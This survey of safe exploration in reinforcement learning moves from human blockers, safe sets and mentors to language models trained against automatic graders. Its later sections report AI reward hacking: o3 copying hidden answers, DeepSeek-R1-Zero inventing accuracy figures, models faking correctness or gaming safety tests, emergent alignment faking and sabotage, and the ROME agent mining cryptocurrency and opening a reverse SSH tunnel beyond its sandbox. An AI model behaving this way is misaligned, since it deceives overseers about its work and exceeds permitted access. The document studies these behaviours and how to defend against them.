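| Environments | TRPO | TRPO with Lagrangian method | Share of TRPO's reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 109% | 33% | 30% |
| Easier versions | 113% | 51% | 45% |
| Harder versions | 106% | 15% | 14% |
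| Point | 144% | 57% | 39% |
| Car | 116% | 37% | 32% |
| Doggo | 69% | 5% | 8% |

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the unconstrained robots earned some of their reward by driving straight through dangerous areas, which a safe policy could not do. Ray and colleagues did not estimate the highest reward a safe policy could achieve, so their results do not show how much of the loss was necessary. The COX-Q experiments do not answer this question either, because they compared COX-Q only with other constrained methods.

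Doggo's result is hard to explain by lost shortcuts alone. Without a limit, the algorithms learned to walk and earned high rewards, while with a limit they earned almost no reward. Walking is not itself unsafe, but a robot that is just learning to walk has little control over where it goes and may cause many unsafe events before it can steer around anything. If the penalty grows too quickly, it can suppress walking before the robot learns to do it safely. An agent can therefore fail to learn a strategy that is well within the limit, because it would have to pass through unsafe policies to learn it.

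## Human blockers, safe sets and mentors: learning without a catastrophic trial

A cost limit still allows some unsafe events, so it is inadequate when a single mistake could kill someone or destroy the robot. To avoid even the first catastrophe, an agent needs information beyond its own trials, such as a person who blocks dangerous actions, an assumption about which untried actions are safe, or a mentor who demonstrates what to do.

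### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game while an agent played it. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The researchers set it to block even doubtful actions, because missing a catastrophe was worse than interfering needlessly.

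Nothing that happens in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

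Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but agents still died about 100 times per million frames.

For comparison, other agents received large penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked them after human oversight ended. Their catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties, and later updates can erase what it learned from them. Even after one agent mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

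The failure in Road Runner involved a specification exploit. The player is a bird chased by a coyote. Agents earn more points on the first level than on the second, which takes a long time to master, so they learn to die at a moment that makes them repeat the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples. Any death it missed could earn extra reward, so training strengthened the behavior that the Blocker could not recognize.

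The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The Pong Blocker was more reliable and stopped every catastrophe, even when they connected it to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Human labor is the other obstacle. The time a person must spend is

C = t × ρ × N

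where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days, so a more careful agent makes the Blocker much more expensive to train. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising an agent in Montezuma's Revenge until it had seen every room with a ledge would take at least a year.

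They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Many real accidents result from earlier decisions, and by the time the danger is obvious, there may be no safe action left.

Robotics researchers have since tried to automate more of the supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy to decide when to take over, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person available as backup. This could save a lot of labor, but a learned supervisor may also miss cases where it should intervene, as the Road Runner Blocker did.

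### Expanding from a safe start

Safe-set methods replace the overseer with an assumption that similar choices are about equally safe. A well-known example is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to tune the controllers of four-rotor drones. Engineers supply settings they know are safe and a minimum acceptable level of performance. After each experiment, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates how well untested settings would perform and how uncertain each estimate is. SafeOpt considers only settings that are safe according to the model. Among those that might beat the current best or enlarge the safe set, it tests the one with the most uncertain performance.

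As *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) points out, SafeOpt is for problems in which a decision does not change the agent's state. A robot exploring a hillside has the additional problem that it may reach a safe spot and be unable to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to skiing into a valley that has no lift. They require that the agent can always return. Suppose the operator recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S. The exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy such that

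Pr(the agent gets home from S) ≥ δ

where δ is the required level of safety, such as 98%. The probability takes account of the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough if the agent cannot tell whether it lies to the left or the right.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that rejects some acceptable policies. They tested this condition by simulating a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometer area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each rover reduced the uncertainty in its height map.

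| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| no requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover that didn't have to be able to return soon got stuck in a crater, so the safety requirement helped exploration. Among the other rovers, those with looser requirements learned more. But requiring a 70% chance of return permits a 30% chance of losing the rover, and requiring a 100% chance made safe exploration impossible.

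SafeMDP, the algorithm that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, introduced, combines a return requirement with SafeOpt's expanding safe set. It certifies a new state s as safe if, for some state s′ already in the safe set,

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the safety value at s′, d is the distance between s and s′, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, and h is the minimum acceptable value. The agent must also be able to reach s and return through certified states. It then considers the states where a measurement might let it certify new ones, and visits the most uncertain of them.

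They proved that, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can certify as safe from its starting point, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires a finite number of states, actions with known and predictable effects, a safe starting set and a correct value of L. In a simulated 120-by-70-meter area of Mars, the algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable terrain without attempting an unsafe action. However, the experiment used narrower uncertainty margins than the proof requires, because the full margins would have made the rover very cautious.

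### A good region that the agent never reaches

In a simple example, six cells form a row, with a large reward in the last one. The agent starts in cell 1 and can measure a cell's safety value exactly by visiting it. A cell is safe if its value is at least 0. The designer assumes that this value changes by at most 1 between neighboring cells, so L = 1.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
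| True safety value | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The measurement in cell 1 guarantees that cell 2 has a value of at least 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so the agent may enter it. The measurement in cell 2 guarantees at least 0.2 for cell 3. But the value of 0.8 in cell 3 guarantees only −0.2 for cell 4, and the earlier cells guarantee even less. The agent therefore stops at cell 3 and never collects the reward, although every cell on the way is safe.

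The agent's caution is justified given what it knows, because the first three cells could have the same values in another world where cell 4 has a value of −0.1. That world also satisfies the designer's assumption, and the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart without entering cell 4. If the designer had assumed L = 0.6, the agent would have reached the reward in the first world but entered the unsafe cell in the second. The measurements from the first three cells fit both assumptions, so the designer would have to choose between them on other grounds.

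Smaller steps can sometimes help. If the agent could stop partway between cells 3 and 4, a safety value of 0.8 would certify the next 0.8 of the distance, and the agent might get across by taking new measurements along the way. But if unsafe ground surrounds the good region, an agent that is forbidden to enter unsafe ground can't travel through it to the good region, however finely it measures.

### Learning from behavior that is already safe

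*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids unsafe trials by separating the policy that collects experience from the policy the agent learns. The first, called the behavior policy, must stay within a set of safe states. It need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough to provide useful data. Engineers can build it from an existing controller or train it on recordings that contain no unsafe states.

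From this experience, the agent learns a value Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action next, which is risky here because the agent may overestimate actions it has never tried. Safe-support Q-learning adds a KL penalty for departing from the behavior policy π_b. The resulting policy is

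π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where a smaller λ gives more weight to reward. Suppose that the behavior policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and that their Q-values are 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the new policy chooses B about 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.5 about 45%. For actions outside the behavior policy, the algorithm substitutes a very small probability for zero to keep the penalty finite, so a large enough error in Q could still make such an action likely.

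Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes in the ice, and CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. In FrozenLake, the learned policy outperformed the behavior policy that supplied its data. In CartPole, agents that reached the maximum score kept the pole closer to upright than those trained with other methods. But when the behavior policy was a poor estimate based on recordings, the agent became too cautious and scored badly.

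The method assumes, without proving, that the behavior policy is safe, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to satisfy in complex environments. Within the safe set, the agent can find combinations of actions that nobody demonstrated as a whole, but it has no reliable evidence about anything outside it.

### Why an agent that must become optimal has to take every risk

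Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this kind of restriction is unavoidable. If an agent is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, then, under a mild assumption about the real environment, it will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. An agent becomes optimal in this sense if its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent that falls into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible inside it.

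The "No Heaven" assumption is that, in the real environment, the agent never gets close to receiving the maximum reward forever. The theorem also depends on whether destruction remains possible. Destruction remains possible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan of finite length would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. If such opportunities stop, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world could find some way to destroy itself.

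The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries a certain plan exactly three times, although it keeps getting opportunities to try it again. A second world is identical to the real one until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum. This world is also computable, so the agent must become optimal there too. But it never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experience in both worlds and keeps earning less than the maximum. In the second world, it never becomes optimal because it repeatedly passes up a much better plan, which contradicts the guarantee.

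The same reasoning applies to any finite number of attempts, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often as long as the opportunities recur, including plans that could destroy it. If each attempt at such a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per attempt, that chance is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

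The theorem gives no timescale, and it does not predict that ordinary reinforcement learning agents will destroy themselves, since they have no guarantee of optimality. It shows that designers who want safety must give up that guarantee. One way is to let the agent judge whether exploring is worth the risk, so that it no longer has to try everything. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. After trying the second action at step 100 without success, the agent estimates only about a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give 1. It reasonably stops trying it, though it may miss a better reward.

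### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor, who then chooses its actions. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero.

In tests on 10-by-10 grids with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, Mentee could defer to a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also earned more than three agents designed to become optimal everywhere, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. But the proof for Mentee does not guarantee overall safety, because the agent can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs.

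The person who trained the Blocker had to recognize dangerous actions, while a mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better solution if the overseer can recognize every dangerous action, since it interferes less with a successful agent. But a person might not recognize a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous, even though they would never carry it out. In such cases, the agent is safer relying on the mentor's actions than on the mentor's ability to spot danger.

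In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) tried to make the agent's own actions safer too. Their agent assigns a probability to each of a set of possible models of the world. It takes the most likely models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, then selects the policy with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose one model has a probability of 80% and another 20%. A new action would earn 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, while a familiar action would earn 0.5 under both. The new action has the higher average, 0.74. But with β = 95%, the agent must consider both models, so it chooses the familiar action.

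When the mentor might do much better than this cautious policy, the agent may ask for help. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero. They also proved that for a very wide range of possible events, designers can set β high enough that the agent will probably never cause a given event unless the mentor has caused it first. Unlike cost limits, this method does not require designers to describe the event in advance.

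This protection requires the agent's set of models to include the true one, and the calculations are intractable in general. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a level of pessimism that prevents an unprecedented accident may also prevent a novel strategy.

### How much help the agent needs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, calculated how often an agent must ask a mentor for help. In their model, the agent faces T situations in turn, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. They measure performance by regret, which is the mentor's chance of getting through all T situations safely minus the agent's. They also assume that applying the mentor's advice for one situation to another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two, so the agent can reuse advice in similar situations.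 SafeMDP relies on a similar smoothness assumption.

Even so, the first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of situations, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where advice about one group gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most groups. Each wrong guess may add only a small risk, but after 10,000 actions with a 0.1% risk each, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 0.005%.

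The result improves if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that standard methods can learn. The agent can then follow a learned approximation of the mentor and ask for help when a situation is far from those in which it has received relevant advice. If n numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table gives both quantities for a million situations but omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bounds depend on n.

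| Numbers describing a situation | Requests for help | Extra chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | about 250,000 | 6% |
| 10 | about 720,000 | 52% |

Both bounds eventually become favorable as T grows, but when ten numbers describe each situation, they guarantee very little after a million situations. A robot's camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a useful guarantee would need a much more compact description in which nearby situations call for similar actions. The mentor must also be almost always safe, because the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide such a mentor, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

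Avoiding catastrophe is also easier than doing a job well, since an agent can often stay safe by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. It proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help. The mentor starts in the same place but follows a separate path, so an agent that falls into a trap is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it.

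People value reinforcement learning because it can surpass them, so matching a mentor is a modest goal. In earlier work that Plaut and colleagues discuss, Kosoy proved that an agent can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result applies to environments with a finite number of states, and the mentor may take the best action very rarely. If a human mentor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's Move 37, an agent that waited for a demonstration would need to ask about that position 10,000 times on average to see the move once.

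## Language models trained against automatic graders

When developers train a language model on mathematics and programming, the model writes many answers to each problem, and a program called a grader scores them. The grader might compare the last line of a solution with a stored answer or run the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a computer can check the answers without human help. Developers rarely confine the model to safe actions or give it a mentor during this training.

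An automatic grader checks only part of what the designers want. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, or write a program that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs and fails on all others. Both earn the same reward as a sound solution.

### How one success in sixteen spreads

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

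Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose 1 of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.9, and each failed attempt has one of about −0.26. More generally, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

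| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Advantage of each success without dividing by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

A success that occurs once in the group counts almost four times as much as one that occurs in half of the attempts. Some developers leave out the division by s, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. GRPO normally applies the advantage to every token in the attempt, so it also reinforces steps that contributed nothing to the success.

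The advantage is 3.87 whether the one successful attempt solved the problem or fooled the test. If one attempt solves the problem and three others fool the test, each of the four has an advantage of 1.73, so fooling the test receives three times as much total reinforcement as solving the problem.

### Counting the groups that succeed

When every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successful groups a model needs before it learns a rare action. They built a text game in which a player has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. On a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. On a changed chest, only the hammer works. If a share ν of chests has changed, the probability that a given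 chest is one of them after k failures of the key is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

With ν = 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and switches if both attempts fail.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games, which let them control how often the models saw a timely switch. They then applied reinforcement learning for 102,400 attempts, using a variant of GRPO that does not divide by s. Models that had often seen the switch improved. During reinforcement learning, their probability of choosing the hammer after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, and after two failures it rose from 56% to 77%. Both changes brought them closer to the best strategy.

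When the switch made up 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions a model had seen, none of 90 training runs learned it. The key still worked on most chests and kept earning reward, so training reduced the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

Between these extremes, a run usually learned the switch for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool, or for none. The outcome depended mainly on the expected number of groups with at least one successful attempt, meaning one that switches at the right moment and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could compute this number before training. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, and adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number. Half of the runs learned the switch when this number was about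 35, one in ten at about 10, and nine in ten at about 80.

The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. Only 1 of 10 runs learned the switch with 400 groups of 256 attempts, while 9 of 10 learned it when the same total number of attempts was split into groups of 4 or 16. Longer training also helped. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

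The same count applies to exploits, although the game contained none. In the first section's example, an exploit turns up in 1 attempt in 1,000 and a novel strategy in 1 in 10,000. With 16 attempts per group, a run would need about 2,200 groups for 35 of them, on average, to contain the exploit, and about 22,000 for 35 to contain the novel strategy. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, but the tenfold difference does not depend on it. A developer who knew about an exploit could estimate how often the untrained model uses it and predict whether the model was likely to learn it in a planned run.

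That forecast could still underestimate how far the exploit would spread. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of changing tools after repeated failure.

### New strategies or sharper old ones

If training only reinforces what the model already does occasionally, it may never produce anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It compared models trained on verifiable rewards with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models did better when k was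 large.

For example, suppose a test has ten problems and the base model has a 5% chance of solving each one on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did introduce new reasoning patterns.

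The hammer experiments suggest that a trained model might solve fewer kinds of problems because a rare correct approach that does not turn up in time loses probability to approaches that succeed more often. They also suggest that some of these limits come from the training budget, since the rare switch appeared with longer training. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so calling an approach absent from the base model can only mean that it did not appear in the samples drawn.

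Pass@k can reward guessing because it gives a model many attempts. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. A high score at large k is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning unless someone checks the steps.

Nvidia researchers disputed Yue and colleagues' conclusion in 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. A KL penalty kept the model near a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer one so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the conclusion, for training that presents problems in a planned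 order.

If training only sharpens behavior the base model already has, developers could find most exploits in advance by drawing a very large number of samples from that model. If long training builds strategies that the base model practically never produces, this search would miss them.

Other researchers have tried to stop the narrowing itself. DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in 2025, loosens a limit that GRPO and related methods place on each update. These methods typically stop reinforcing a token once its probability passes 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the attempt. A token that starts at 1% meets this limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can reach certainty without meeting it. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8. If every update took a token exactly to the upper limit, going from 1% to 50% would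 take 22 updates under the old rule and 16 under the new one.

DAPO also discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and samples more problems until the batch is full, so every group contributes to the update. Both changes help preserve rare successes during training, and entropy falls more slowly. Neither change depends on how an attempt earned its reward, so they help a rare token that begins an exploit as much as one that begins a new proof.

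### Exploit rates in finished models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often finished models use such shortcuts. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis, file reconstruction and program optimization. Each model worked on an isolated computer with a command line and Python. The tasks could be solved honestly, and the instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A separate program recomputed the correct results, and logs recorded whether the model had tampered with tests, read hidden answers or faked a required step.

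OpenAI's o3 was given a task that required searching a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight commands. It listed the task's folders, found a file containing the answers and copied them in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the trained model was never loaded. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file.

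DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to produce R1-Zero. Thaman's setup has about 275 scored evaluations per model, so these rates correspond to roughly 38 exploits for R1-Zero and 2 for V3, a difference that chance alone is very unlikely to explain. The published rates for separate task types are harder to interpret, because a figure such as 0.4% cannot be a simple proportion of so few evaluations.

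Thaman describes the comparison as observational because the models' later training differed in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning. Other companies' models show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models, which rely more on reinforcement learning, ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning.

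Harder tasks led to more exploits. Thaman made versions of the tasks with larger files, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 commands instead of 12. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, V3's to 3.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8%.

Difficulty can also make exploits easier to learn during training. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts solve a problem honestly and one passes by exploiting a flaw in the test. The group has nine successes, and the exploit's advantage is 0.88. If the problem is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, the exploit is the only success and its advantage is 3.87. A developer who adds very difficult problems to encourage new strategies therefore also creates groups in which training can reinforce only an exploit.

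Thaman protected the tests better by randomizing intermediate results, checking each step, limiting file access and making the graders reject malformed answers. This cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved stayed almost the same, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Reading the models' reasoning would have missed some exploits, because 28% came without any stated rationale. The protections addressed known shortcuts, but Thaman expects stronger models to find subtler ones.

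### Exploits and side effects during training

The benchmark tested models after training, but a team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM Research tracked exploits as models learned them. IBM's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training environments where the team planted loopholes.

| Environment | What models learned to do |
|---|---|
| Answering harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles | refuse harmful requests only when the style resembled a safety test |
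| Reporting whether one's own answers are correct, with occasional audits | claim to be correct regardless of the truth |
| Summarizing texts for a score based on overlapping words | raise the overlap at the expense of a useful summary |
| Submitting code in a file that also contains a score | change the score |

In the first two environments, models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it, and then used it more and more. In the summarizing task, copying words was rewarded from the beginning, so models didn't need to discover the exploit by chance.

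The self-grading task shows how the environment can turn a chance event into a stable habit. Suppose a model earns 1 point for calling its answer correct, or −1 if an audit finds that the answer is wrong, and 0 for admitting an error. If audits cover a share q of the answers, a false claim earns 1 − 2q points on average, which is more than admitting the error earns whenever q is less than half. When audits cover 10% of answers, a false claim earns 0.8 points on average, so a model that makes one by accident will usually receive a reward for it.

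IBM Research also found that an exploit learned in one environment could transfer to another or help the model find a different exploit sooner. Student models trained on an exploiting model's answers also cheated more. The exploits spread much as the hammer habit spread between obstacles. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, their experiments provide good evidence about how exploits spread but little evidence about how often ordinary training environments contain loopholes. The exploits also appeared alongside real improvements, so a developer watching only task performance could easily overlook them.

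A less controlled case is ROME, a language-model agent for programming and other tasks that take many steps. *Let It Flow* (2025) explains that ROME's developers packaged each training task with instructions, a fixed software environment and tests. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the developers, who are affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, found the agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during training. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system that gives an outside computer a way in. No prompt had asked for either action, and both went beyond the sandbox's intended limits.

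Internal security alarms drew attention to the behavior, and the developers tightened restrictions and changed the training. The agent's command-line software could already intercept destructive commands, but mining destroys nothing and instead takes computing power that the owner wanted for something else.

Mining would not help a program pass its tests, so the incident fits the definition of unsafe exploration better than that of a specification exploit. Training could still make such behavior more common. If an agent starts mining during an attempt and then solves the task, a method that assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt will reinforce the mining commands along with the solution. This is only one possible cause, since ROME's developers used their own learning algorithm and Axios does not explain why the behavior arose.

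None of these studies shows how the exploit rate changes when only the breadth of exploration varies. V3 and R1-Zero differ in much of their training, the IBM experiments used planted loopholes, and ROME was an incident rather than an experiment. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled how often a model tried a rare action, but that action was honest. Çağatan and Zhao varied the entropy bonus in their grid version of the boat race, but their models either kept the exploit or produced nonsense, so the results do not show how breadth affects the balance between exploits and new strategies.

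Researchers could directly test whether wider search produces more exploits in language models by training several copies of one model on the same problems with the same grader, changing only the temperature or the entropy bonus. They would then count honest successes and exploits separately, using checks that played no part in the reward. Until someone does this, the claim rests on calculations like those above and on comparisons with other explanations.

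### What a learned exploit does to the rest of the model

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a model to behave harmfully in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on such tests, then trained it in real programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

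Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. Because the researchers had given the model information about the exploits, it didn't have to do most of the searching itself. Their experiment shows what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but not how soon a model would discover the same exploits unaided. Thaman cites a related result from Taylor and colleagues, who found that models trained on examples of minor cheating also cheated in new settings and sometimes caused unrelated harm.

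One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This does not stop the model from learning the exploit, but it greatly reduced the wider misbehavior. A likely explanation is that rewarding an exploit also reinforces a disregard for what the developers want, unless the instructions permit the exploit, in which case the model can cheat and still be following them.

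*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation as a partial remedy because it narrows the gap between what developers intend and what the grader rewards, but can still lead to undesirable behavior elsewhere. It also leaves developers with a model that exploits its tests, so they still have to repair the grader if they want honest solutions. Preventing the exploit also worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, but developers can do this only if they know about the exploit.

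### When a model works for the grader

A model could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a strategy more general than any single exploit. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because it looks the same as pursuing the task itself whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

They separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what the grader and the developers preferred. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model's behavior follows what it believes the grader prefers, the two copies will act differently.

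The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Researchers applied the method to early and late versions of o3 from a training run meant only to improve capability, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
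|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

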